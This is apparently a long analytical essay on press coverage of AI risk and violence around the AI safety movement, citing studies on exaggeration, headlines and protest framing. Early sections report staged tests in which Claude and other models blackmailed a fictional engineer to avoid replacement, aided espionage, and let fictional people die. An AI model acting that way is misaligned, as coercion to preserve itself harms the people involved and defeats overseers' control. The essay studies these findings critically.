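These headlines are examples, not a representative sample, but none of them mentions that the testers had removed the milder options. That condition probably matters most for judging how the model might behave elsewhere.

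### Whether the result mattered

One could conclude that the headlines were wrong and there was nothing to worry about. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, comes close to that view of this kind of research in general. It argues that safety researchers look only for evidence that AI is dangerously independent, because they have a stake in finding it. The group wrote that "AI autonomy disappears from the plot" once researchers disclose exactly how they set up a test.

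In this case, the disclosed test design doesn't explain away the result. Anthropic described the design, including the instruction about long-term goals, and reported no instruction to threaten anyone. The model could have accepted its replacement in every run, and removing the option to send polite emails doesn't explain why it usually made a threat instead.

The blackmail test was staged, as car crash tests are, but that doesn't make its result fake. Crash tests, however, imitate common accidents, while nobody knows how often an office assistant will come across this combination of emails. Anthropic itself thought the behaviour didn't reflect a tendency "present in ordinary contexts". Jan Leike, who led its safety work, told Axios that behaviour like this justified robust testing, while the company insisted that the released version was safe.

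In June 2025 Anthropic published a follow-up study of 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. According to Fortune (2025), the models would normally refuse harmful requests, but sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when they had no ethical way to reach their goals. In an extreme case, models allowed fictional people to die. The follow-up makes it hard to dismiss the May result as a quirk of one model, but it is weaker support than an independent replication because the same company ran both studies. Fortune also reported that the experiments left the models "few options", a condition missing from the May headlines.

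### Tests and incidents in 2026

By 2026 newspapers were also reporting on things that AI agents had apparently done outside the laboratory, so it mattered more whether a story was about a test. Some sources on AI incidents made this hard to tell. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, lists the HuffPost article as a numbered report, so anyone who treated every report there as a case of real harm would include a threat against a fictional engineer.

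The OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), an entry in the international economic organisation's incident monitor, handled a similar finding more carefully. A later Claude model had blackmailed and cheated in high-pressure simulations. The entry's AI-generated summary mentions the simulations and adds that no real-world harm occurred. The monitor covers hazards as well as incidents, and "hazard" is a reasonable word for a worrying test result. But someone who knows only that the finding is in an incident monitor could easily take it for an incident.

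The opposite mistake is to assume that a reported event was staged. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that an AI agent had "bullied" a Denver engineer after he rejected code it had submitted to a software project. The Internet Governance Project suspected a public relations campaign by Anthropic, partly because the Journal had printed a large picture of the company's chief executive. The group asked whether the engineer had been part of an experiment, but offered no evidence that he had.

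Some of its other questions were good, though: which model was involved, whether a person had told it to submit the code, and whether anyone had instructed it to react angrily to a rejection. A reporter who has the answers can give them in two or three sentences, so readers don't have to guess what kind of story they are reading.

### Exaggeration before the news

People tend to blame journalists when science news is exaggerated. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked whether the exaggeration was there before journalists saw the research. They compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original journal articles and the 668 resulting news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the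 journal article did.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News that had it when the release did | News that had it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal or cell research to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

When causal claims were exaggerated in the press release, 81% of the news was exaggerated too, compared with 18% when they were not. The odds of exaggerated news were therefore about 20 times higher with an exaggerated release (roughly 4.3 to 1, against 0.22 to 1).

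The exaggeration didn't seem to bring much extra publicity. About 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Releases that included a caveat about a causal claim were no less likely to get coverage than those without one.

None of this proves that the press releases caused the exaggerated news, because some studies may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. But universities can change their own releases. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that overstated causal claims became less common after the 2014 research.

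Anthropic's system card stated the limits of the test, but headlines overstated the finding anyway, which doesn't fit the usual pattern. The articles were more accurate, which suggests that a careful source does more to prevent exaggeration in the body of a story than in its headline. Anthropic could have helped by putting the 84% figure and the two-option design in the same sentence, and the health research gives little reason to think this would have reduced coverage.

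### Words that attribute intentions

Some of the dramatic language came from Anthropic, which titled the passage "Opportunistic blackmail" and wrote of the model's "strong preference" for ethical means. Reporters went further. The Decoder wrote that Claude sometimes showed "a mind of its own", and Fortune described models acting "to protect their interests". Such wording is anthropomorphic, attributing human qualities to something that isn't human. Critics worry that it leads people to misunderstand what AI systems are and can do.

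Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether anthropomorphic wording changes readers' opinions. They edited explanatory articles about AI into two versions with the same content. In one, for example, nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Half the reading packets were about language models and half about systems that recommend films and products. Before and after reading seven or eight pages, American participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. Another group read articles that warned of catastrophe. After removing people who failed a reading test, the team had 815 responses.

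The team analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they pooled the two technologies, the data favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the last. The catastrophe articles did change readers' opinions on whether AI was good or bad for society, where the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. Those readers also lost confidence in safety testing. That group had only 97 people, and the team compared their answers with their own earlier ones rather than with those of a control group.

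If the same holds for news stories, replacing "Claude threatened" with "Claude generated a threatening message" would do little for readers. Telling them about the missing options would be more useful. But the participants read neutral explainers, which is quite different from glancing at a headline about blackmail. Small effects could also add up over years, a possibility Hou and colleagues leave open.

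### What an accurate headline would cost

Editors have a commercial reason to prefer alarming words, but it is weaker than many people think. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used data from Upworthy, a website that showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Their main analysis covered 12,448 experiments from 2013 to 2015. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%.

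The 2.3% increase is relative to the existing click rate, which is itself small. If 100,000 people see a headline with the study's average click rate, 1.39%, it gets 1,390 clicks. One more negative word raises the rate to about 1.42% (1.39% × 1.023), which gives 1,422 clicks, or 32 more. Someone who mistook the 2.3% for percentage points would expect a rate of 3.69% and 2,300 extra clicks.

Alarming headlines don't reliably get more clicks either. Words associated with sadness raised the click rate, but words associated with fear slightly lowered it, contrary to what Robertson and colleagues had predicted. Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the Upworthy archive, reported that 22% of its experiments might not have been properly randomised. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those experiments and got nearly identical results.

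Facebook data seem to point the other way. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, examined about 6 million posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than others, with no clear overall difference in shares. Both findings can be right, because Upworthy varied the wording for a single story and counted clicks, while the Facebook study compared different stories and had no click data. People may well open a negative story without wanting to "like" it.

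An accurate headline for the 2025 result might be "In staged test with no other way to avoid replacement, Anthropic AI usually tried blackmail, company says". It has 17 words, against 11 for the BBC's, but longer headlines did slightly better on Upworthy. It also keeps the small benefit of a negative word, because it includes "blackmail". It is less surprising, though, because the reader learns the test conditions before learning about the blackmail.

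Nobody has measured how many clicks that loses. The loss could be much more than 2.3%, since whole headlines differ far more than single words. In one Upworthy experiment on a cannabis story, the best of four headlines had a click rate of 0.94% and the worst 0.58%. A newsroom could find out by showing both versions to its readers. If space is the problem, "Cornered in staged test, Anthropic AI usually tried blackmail" is only nine words, though it leaves out that the company published the finding itself.

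## The OpenAI office lockdown, the Zizian killings and reporting on movements

The blackmail headlines of 2025 presented a scenario set in one fictional office as a forecast for every user. Reports of violence can similarly generalize from one person to everyone who shares some of that person's beliefs.

It is sometimes reasonable to judge a movement by one violent man. That he once joined is weak evidence about the movement, because any movement with thousands of followers will include a few dangerous people. The evidence is much better if he helped run the movement, if its leaders encouraged or excused what he did, or if they saw trouble coming and told nobody. The best evidence would be a rate of violence that could be compared with the rate among similar people outside the movement. Nobody has such a rate for people who fear AI, because nobody knows how many of them there are.

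### The Zizian cases

Between 2022 and 2025, six people died in incidents connected with a small circle of young people, many of them computer scientists. They had been on the edge of the Bay Area's rationalist community, the social world around LessWrong. The press calls them Zizians, after "Ziz", the nickname of the woman the authorities describe as their apparent leader. A critic in the rationalist community coined the term "Zizians" in an anonymous post, and the people it describes don't use it.

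| Deaths | Who faces charges | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the circle, California, November 2022 | Two associates, over an attack on a landlord, who shot her | Trial due in January 2027 |
| A married couple, Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Their daughter | No verdict |
| The same landlord, California, January 2025 | One associate | No verdict |
| A Border Patrol agent and a member of the circle, Vermont, January 2025 | The driver of the car the agent had stopped, over the agent's death | Pretrial disputes about evidence |

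No court has convicted anyone of these killings. Early in 2026, seven people were in jail in three states, all awaiting trial, according to *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, an AP story published by WHYY. Ramer's *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* reports that in June prosecutors charged the Pennsylvania couple's daughter. She had earlier denied any role.

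The Vermont suspect has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. Her lawyer wrote that there were "reasons to question the accuracy and forthrightness" of the official accounts of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). A hearing in late September was the first in over a year, and the judge complained about how slowly the two sides were exchanging evidence (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). The alleged leader will represent herself in a federal gun case in Maryland (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). Prosecutors haven't charged her with any of the killings.

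Reports usually describe the group as "linked to six deaths", which is accurate but easy to misread as six victims. Two of the dead belonged to the group. The landlord shot one, in self-defence by his own account, and a border agent shot the other.

### Which belief gets into the headline

The AP story lists four subjects on which the group seems to hold radical beliefs: veganism, animal rights, gender identity and artificial intelligence. Editors have emphasized different ones. A New York Times headline read "She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then the Killings Started", and the Guardian's headline followed the same pattern. The Independent wrote of "radical vegans". The Washington Examiner's *Proceedings paused against ‘Zizian’ murder suspect following competency claims* called them a "transgender death cult". A journalist who covers the case said in the newsletter iosphere that he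 found the group hard to describe and usually called them a "disunited group of radical vegans" who had split from the rationalists, a description that doesn't mention AI.

Each of these descriptions has some basis, but none gives a motive. The Times and Guardian headlines put a fear of AI first and the deaths second, with only the word "then" between them, so readers will naturally infer that the fear caused the deaths. The accounts prosecutors and police have given so far don't rely on that link. They involve a rent dispute with a landlord, the killing of a man who was due to testify, and a traffic stop. Nobody has publicly established why the couple in Pennsylvania died.

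The history does involve AI safety, though. The alleged leader came to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalist and effective altruist movements. In 2019 she and three others protested at an event run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills and had stopped inviting her. One of the murder suspects described himself as a former follower of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Reporters have good reason to explain this history, but it concerns people who fell out with the community, so it is poor evidence of what the community wants.

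Outlets around the world published "explainer" pieces after the alleged leader's arrest in February 2025, according to Longreads' *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025), which recommended Wired's much longer account. Longreads called the story "an explanatory minefield", with good reason. The explainers had to introduce ideas such as "timeless decision theory", an unusual theory of rational choice, to readers who wanted to know about a shooting. A reporter explaining such ideas may be tempted to treat their strangeness as proof that they caused the violence.

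Former associates and rationalists have disputed parts of the coverage. Danielson, who had worked on AI safety and helped to start a housing project on boats with the alleged leader, wrote a first-hand account of her in *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character*, hoping to clarify matters and repair some relationships. A commenter asked how Danielson could claim to have left the group in March 2022 when local police had reported seeing Danielson at the landlord's property on the day of the November attack. Danielson replied that the report was mistaken, that logs showed Danielson was on the other side of the country, and that police had since confirmed this. This is Danielson's account, but it shows how people can still bring up a detail from a first police report long afterwards.

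The San Francisco Chronicle transcribed a 1,500-word statement that a murder suspect dictated over a jail phone and addressed to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

The coverage also affected the case. AP published an article about the six deaths the day before police in Maryland arrested the alleged leader and two others, who were living in trucks on private land. According to WHYY, a state trooper testified that a dispatcher had told him about the article. He said the coverage, the group's tactical gear and the way they had parked the trucks all made him more suspicious, so he wanted to identify them before they left. Sworn testimony that a news story influenced someone's actions is rare. The article seems to have helped police catch a fugitive, although the gear alone might have been enough. But a lawyer for one of the other two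 has since had to argue that her client shouldn't be in jail "because of the company in which he was arrested".

### The lockdown at OpenAI

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. Wired's first report, *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, relied on a message from the company's internal Slack and an emergency call police received just before 11 am. The Slack message described a man "from StopAI" who had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Wired more carefully called him someone "previously associated" with the group.

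He co-founded Stop AI, which campaigns to end the development of smarter-than-human AI. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and murder people, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Before that, he had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI said publicly at the time that it had expelled him, informed the police and alerted AI companies' security teams, though it knew of no specific threat.

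Nine days after the lockdown, Gizchina's *Anti-AI extremists' violent threats force OpenAI to lock San Francisco office* (2025) referred in its headline to several extremists and several threats. The article itself described one man and one threat, and reported that the group had quickly made clear it did not back him. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* drew a broader conclusion from his case, arguing that warnings of extinction had helped to radicalise him. It supported this with statements in which he treated nearly any action as justified because he expected OpenAI to kill everyone. Those statements make it plausible that the belief influenced him, but they don't show how often it leads other people to make threats.

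In July 2025, four months before the lockdown, a press release by Stop AI (2025) listed him as a co-founder and press contact and promised that the group would "peacefully protest" outside OpenAI. Because he helped build the group, the episode is evidence about Stop AI. He apparently turned against its central rule, and the group threw him out and warned his possible targets. A story that reports only his apparent turn or only the group's response misleads readers.

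Most of what became known later was about the group. The man had disappeared and was still missing in mid-April 2026, so no court had examined the allegations. That month, Stop AI announced that it had also removed another co-founder in 2025. Duffy reported in the CNN story *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Stop AI said the co-founders had made "provocative statements regarding violence".

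### Thirty-four messages

In April 2026, after police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home, reporters looking into his contacts found that he had joined the Discord chat server of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI until it can be made safe. He had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said that none of them contained an explicit call to violence and that he had no role in the group. It also disclosed that one message had been flagged as "ambiguous". *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) includes this detail, but Goldman's longer article on the two groups omits it.

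Anyone can join the server. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation, said her group did not organise its volunteers there. She had a motive to play down the connection, but nothing in the reports contradicts her. Thirty-four messages on an open server are also much weaker evidence about a group than a founder's threats.

The suspect had also joined Stop AI's public forum. According to the group, he introduced himself, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and then stopped posting, several months before the attack. This account is flattering to Stop AI, but if it is right, the group's rule worked at least to the extent of sending him elsewhere.

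Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warned Goldman that it was "easy to conflate all of these groups". He distinguished those that want to use violence to destroy technology from those that want regulation or a pause. He thought it was wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. But he also thought ignoring their concerns was dangerous, because resentment could push people at the margins towards extremes. Nirit Weiss-Blatt disagreed, telling Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric could radicalise young and anxious followers even without any call to violence.

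A fair report needs at least the following differences:

| | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Netherlands, May 2023; PauseAI US is separate | 2024, by people who had been involved in PauseAI |
| Aim | Pause the most advanced AI so that safety measures can catch up | Stop the development of smarter-than-human AI |
| Usual tactics | Lawful demonstrations, meetings with legislators | Protests at company offices, civil disobedience |
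| Breaking the law | Rejects it | Accepts it if nonviolent |
| Violence | Prohibits it | Prohibits it; removed co-founders over statements about it |
| Contact with the April suspect | 34 messages on an open server | Forum membership; stopped posting after a warning |

The two groups split over whether to break the law. Stop AI's founders wanted to use civil disobedience, so, in Elmore's words, "I kicked them out". One of the founders later went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, which Wilkins covered in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*. In December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to keep away from OpenAI. If a court agrees that he defied it, reporters have good reason to call him a lawbreaker. But refusing to eat or to leave a doorway isn't a step towards setting fire to a house, and a word like "extremist"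 hides the difference.

Some headlines used a much broader category. Duffy's referred to "a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement", though her article called the safety movement overwhelmingly peaceful and quoted both groups at length. Besides the attack on Altman's home, she mentioned vandalism of robotaxis and shots reportedly fired into the home of an Indianapolis councilman, where someone had left a note opposing data centres. People angry about a data centre in their district may have no view on whether AI could cause human extinction. *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it’s starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026) used a broader category still, since "sentiment" includes anyone who dislikes AI.

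### "Doomer"

Lozano and Oyekanmi opened their AP story by reporting, based on court documents, that the suspect opposed AI and had written about its purported risk to humanity. Fortune republished the story under a headline that called him "a 20-year-old AI doomer", though the word "doomer" does not appear in AP's text.

The label could describe a protester, a lobbyist or a researcher at an AI company, since it refers only to what they believe. Applying it to a man accused of a crime suggests that his belief explains the act, and it links the act to everyone else given the same label. AP used a longer description, but told readers what he believed and how anyone knew.

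Jason Wolfe, who works on AI alignment at OpenAI, made a similar objection after the company's policy chief criticised some of the talk about AI. Wolfe wrote that it was "bad for the public discourse to lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'". He later read the full remarks and said his impression of them had changed. A news story that quoted only his first post would have exaggerated the disagreement.

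### Disorder and demands

Researchers use the term *protest paradigm* for coverage that typically focuses on spectacle, clashes and odd appearances, relies heavily on officials, and includes little about protesters' demands. The idea goes back to Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee's 1984 study of Hong Kong newspapers, *The Journalistic Paradigm on Civil Protests*. In *Adherence to the Protest Paradigm* (2012), a content analysis of American and international newspapers, Michael Boyle, Douglas McLeod and Cory Armstrong found that a group's tactics influenced how closely coverage followed this pattern more than its goals did.

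Such coverage can change what audiences think. In *Framing Effects of Television News Coverage of Social Protest* (1999), McLeod and Benjamin Detenber showed each of 212 people one of three television reports on the same anarchist protest. The reports differed in how strongly they supported the existing order. People who saw the more supportive versions were more critical of the protesters, less critical of the police and less willing to defend the protesters' right to express their views. The experiment measured reactions right after a single report, not whether they lasted.

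Coverage of AI protests sometimes fits the paradigm and sometimes doesn't. Elmore was flying to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when Altman's home was attacked. When she landed, reporters were asking her about the attacker. Goldman's article mentions the demonstration mainly as what those questions interrupted. Stop AI made national headlines in November 2025 when a member of its legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena on stage, which makes a more entertaining story than a position on AI policy.

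In March 2026, by contrast, when nearly 200 people protested at Anthropic's headquarters, Futurism immediately reported their demand that Dario Amodei publicly commit to pausing development. The article also quoted an organiser on why the group feared AI that could improve itself. Yet its opening sentence said the protesters were calling for "a complete stop to AI development", so even serious coverage of the demand blurred the distinction between pausing and stopping that had divided the movement.

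### Whether radicals help or hurt moderates

Duffy also quoted Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, who said that movements often produce a "radical flank" and that radical outbursts can give the moderate wing more credibility. He was commenting on history and had not studied this case. Research gives his view some support, but the findings depend heavily on what researchers measure.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), with two online experiments and 2,772 participants. One experiment was about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and a second group, whose tactics and aims varied. When the second group used radical tactics, people saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison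 and supported it more. Radical aims alone didn't have this effect.

Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson, Cathy Rogers and a colleague found something similar outside the laboratory in a British study, *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed 1,415 people before and after a week in November 2022 when the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%. The study had no comparison group that had missed the news, so something else that week might explain part of the rise. The protest was also illegal, but it wasn't an attack on anyone.

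Studies of actual violence are less encouraging. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined 106 nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to change a regime or win independence. They found no general benefit from having an armed group fighting for the same cause, and campaigns with one tended to attract fewer participants.

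Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines how Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972 affected press coverage and voting. Nonviolent protests, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, moved coverage towards civil rights, and the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in nearby counties. Violence by protesters moved coverage towards crime and control. To estimate how that violence affected votes, Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to their politics. He concluded that violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points.

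This probably doesn't apply to one man who posted 34 messages on a chat server. A radical flank is part of a movement, and both groups say he wasn't part of theirs. The benefit found in experiments also depended on people seeing two distinct groups, one of which looked milder than the other. Readers who know of only a single "anti-AI movement" can't make that comparison, so they would presumably blame PauseAI without seeing it as the milder group.

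### What Anthropic is watching

AI companies also have to distinguish critics from dangerous people, and they face less scrutiny than newspapers when they do. In September 2026 Daniel Boguslaw reported in the American Prospect that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system" to watch activists who want AI development to slow down. He wrote that the company was taking a "pre-crime" approach, a term from science fiction for punishing people before they have done anything. Anthropic didn't respond to his request for comment, but he quoted enough of its own words for readers to check the claim.

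The clearest evidence for Boguslaw's main point is an August 2026 job advertisement in which Anthropic sought someone to "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats". It listed "activism" among those threats alongside terrorism and crime, much as the headlines group activism with terrorism. In July, Anthropic had told the Wall Street Journal that it tracked "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and the Journal found that several people involved in incidents reported to police were already known to the company.

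Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. On a podcast in 2025, an Anthropic security manager said an outside service had warned his team that a protest in a city would start early, which gave them an hour to take an executive out by another route. In the passages Boguslaw quoted, he didn't say that the protest was about AI or aimed at Anthropic, and avoiding a crowd isn't the same as keeping files on the people in it. Another Anthropic manager spoke of wanting "predictive and preventative threat engagement". The phrase is ugly and vague, and could mean anything from assessing threatening emails to profiling critics. Boguslaw interpreted it as "pre-crime".

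The distinction was already fading when others repeated the story. Common Dreams recast activists as "dissenters" in its headline, *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, and wrote that the advertised job would use a "pre-crime" approach, which made the term sound like part of the job description.

Common Dreams also quoted a legal expert who worried that as AI companies become more hated, they will come under pressure to report too many people to the police, including some who shouldn't be targets. One case shows why it is hard for outsiders to judge whether a report is justified. Anthropic reported a man who had told Claude that he had bought a gun and had Amodei in his sights. He told the San Francisco Standard that he was joking. A company that ignored such a message would look reckless if the sender turned out to be serious, and a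 threat to kill someone isn't dissent. But according to the Standard, Anthropic then refused to show police the messages, citing its own policy, so they had little evidence for deciding whether he was serious.

The published evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic would open a file on someone merely for organising a lawful protest. Its advertisement doesn't rule that out, and the company could clarify this by publishing the rules for adding a person to its list.

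## The firebombing of Sam Altman's home and the first days of reporting

The man who had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's chat server became national news because of what prosecutors say he did before dawn on Friday 10 April 2026. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's affidavit from the following Monday, gives the most detailed official account. According to the affidavit, he threw a firebomb at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns at about 3:37 am, starting a fire on top of a driveway gate, and reached OpenAI's headquarters at about 5:00. There he hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him at the headquarters. Nobody was hurt at either place.

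### From the arrest to the first hearing

On the Friday, KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported the arrest, the two locations and a statement from OpenAI confirming the attack on Altman's home. Police had not released the suspect's name, but the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, and the television station KNTV published it, according to Fox News (2026). Police had not given a motive either, but people immediately began arguing over who had inspired the attack, and Altman joined the argument with a blog post that evening. Early on Sunday there was gunfire near his home, which many outlets reported as a second attack.

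On Monday 13 April, federal prosecutors filed their complaint and officials held a news conference. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) listed eleven state charges, eight over the house and three over the headquarters, and alleged that the suspect travelled from Texas armed and carrying a list of targets. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins accused him of trying to kill Altman and a security guard, though officials had not said whether Altman was at home.

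Until the suspect's public defender, Diamond Ward, spoke outside the courtroom on Tuesday afternoon, readers had heard only from police, prosecutors, OpenAI and people with opinions about AI. A Washington Post reporter had tried on Monday to reach the suspect or his relatives by phone but could not find out whether he had a lawyer. *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home* (Rodriguez, 2026), an AP story, quoted Ward as saying that the suspect had been in a mental health crisis and that the case was a "property crime, at best". In KTVU's *Suspect in Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home*, she pointed out that nobody was injured and said there seemed to be some damage to a gate. Jenkins replied that Ward didn't appear to have read the evidence.

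The damage to the gate doesn't do much to settle whether this was attempted murder, because the charge depends on what a person meant to do, and even an attack that fails completely can qualify. Ward's better argument is about intent. When her client pleaded not guilty on 5 May, she attributed his actions to "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", according to an AP story in Newsday (2026).

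### Where the two cases stand

The suspect faces separate state and federal prosecutions.

| Date in 2026 | State case | Federal case |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | District attorney announces eleven charges, including two of attempted murder | Prosecutors file two charges, over explosives and an unregistered firearm |
| 14 April | Judge orders him held and postpones the arraignment | |
| 1 May | | First appearance; judge orders him detained |
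| 5 May | He pleads not guilty; judge grants a mental health evaluation | |
| 12 May | Judge refuses to release him before trial | Date set for a preliminary hearing |
| 8 July | Judge sets a preliminary hearing for 19 August | Charges still pending |

The state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life. The federal explosives charge carries five to 20 years, and the federal firearm charge carries up to ten.

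In May, Ward asked the judge to release the suspect or set bail at $10,000. She described him as a community college student with a job at a pizzeria and no criminal record. Her colleague Nuha Abusamra asked whether prosecutors would treat the case the same way if the alleged victim weren't a billionaire. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, called that suggestion "offensive and untrue" and said it was luck that nobody had died, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

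In June, police were looking for a possible accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report, based on investigators' records, that an unidentified young woman had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. The call gives police good reason to want to talk to her, but it is weak evidence for the word "co-conspirator" in a headline, since a friend or relative who knew nothing of any plan could have made it.

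The defence had also been seeking mental health diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment. By 8 July it was no longer pursuing diversion, at least for the time being, although the court heard that the suspect had a qualifying diagnosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At the August hearing, a judge was to decide whether the evidence justified a trial. As of the July report, no court had ruled on whether he was guilty.

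### The gunfire of 12 April

At 4:30 on Sunday afternoon, police announced two arrests. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) described officers responding at about 2:56 that morning to "possible shots fired" in Russian Hill, Altman's neighbourhood. A car carrying two people had driven past "a residence" around that time. Officers traced the car's owner, searched a home, seized three guns and booked a 25-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man for negligent discharge. The release did not mention Altman or report that a bullet had hit anything.

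The Standard drew the link to Altman from an initial police report. As other outlets summarised it, a car stopped outside his property at 1:40 am, and the passenger put a hand out of the window and appeared to fire. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman's Home Allegedly Attacked for a Second Time* (2026) noted that this account reportedly came from surveillance footage and Altman's security team. Two days after a firebombing, the guards had good reason to fear another attack. Their account went into the police report, then the Standard, then headlines around the world, without anyone adding a second source.

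Police booked the pair for negligent discharge, which in California means firing a gun so carelessly that someone could get hurt. They did not announce a booking for shooting at an inhabited house, a different and more serious crime. So on Sunday afternoon, detectives didn't seem to be treating this as an attack on Altman's home, though they could have changed their minds later.

Two local reports, CBS News' *2 arrested after shots fired in San Francisco's Russian Hill neighborhood* and KTVU's *2 arrested in SF after reported gunfire in Russian Hill*, followed the release and did not mention Altman. KTVU added that police had not confirmed whether the seized guns were used. Both stories have held up, but they also left out Friday's firebombing of a house in the same neighbourhood, which people nearby would have wanted to know about. heise online's *Attack on Sam Altman's home* covered both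 events without linking them. It reported shots in the immediate vicinity and said the circumstances were unclear.

Other outlets were less careful. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) attributed its headline claim to police, but their release didn't say that gunfire had struck the house. An officer may have told ABC more in private, but the article doesn't make that clear. The Independent's *Shots fired at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026) also said gunfire had struck the house. Both outlets sensibly cautioned that nobody knew whether the pair had targeted the home deliberately, but this left readers believing that a bullet had hit the house and that only the motive was in doubt.

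Other outlets put caveats in the text but not in the headline, as happened with the blackmail test. The Decoder ran the headline *Sam Altman's San Francisco home hit by drive-by shooting*, but wrote in the article that someone had "apparently" fired a shot at the property. The Daily Wire's *AI-Related Violence Spikes, CEO Targeted* later said that the incident would count as AI-related violence if someone confirmed a connection to Altman. SFist's *Two Arrested in Shooting Near Sam Altman's Home Following Separate Firebomb Attack* (2026) used the more accurate word "near", but mixed the police release with the Standard's account, so readers couldn't tell which details police had announced.

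On Monday morning, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the gunfire was unrelated to Altman and there was no indication anyone had targeted his home. Fox's story was among the better ones because it described a "possible gunshot" near the home and noted that police had not named Altman.

The denial travelled much less well than the original report:

- The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) included it, along with a warning that the question was unresolved. But the same article called the two incidents "attacks" and ended by listing a critical investigation, a firebombing, a plea for calm "and then gunfire". The order is correct, but the list invites readers to see one story where there may be two.
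- Gizmodo, also on Monday, quoted an emailed OpenAI statement about political violence but not the company's denial.
- Engadget's *Two suspects have been arrested for allegedly shooting at Sam Altman's house* (2026) got an update early on Tuesday. The update concerned the firebombing suspect, and the article still said that the house might have been the target of a second attack.
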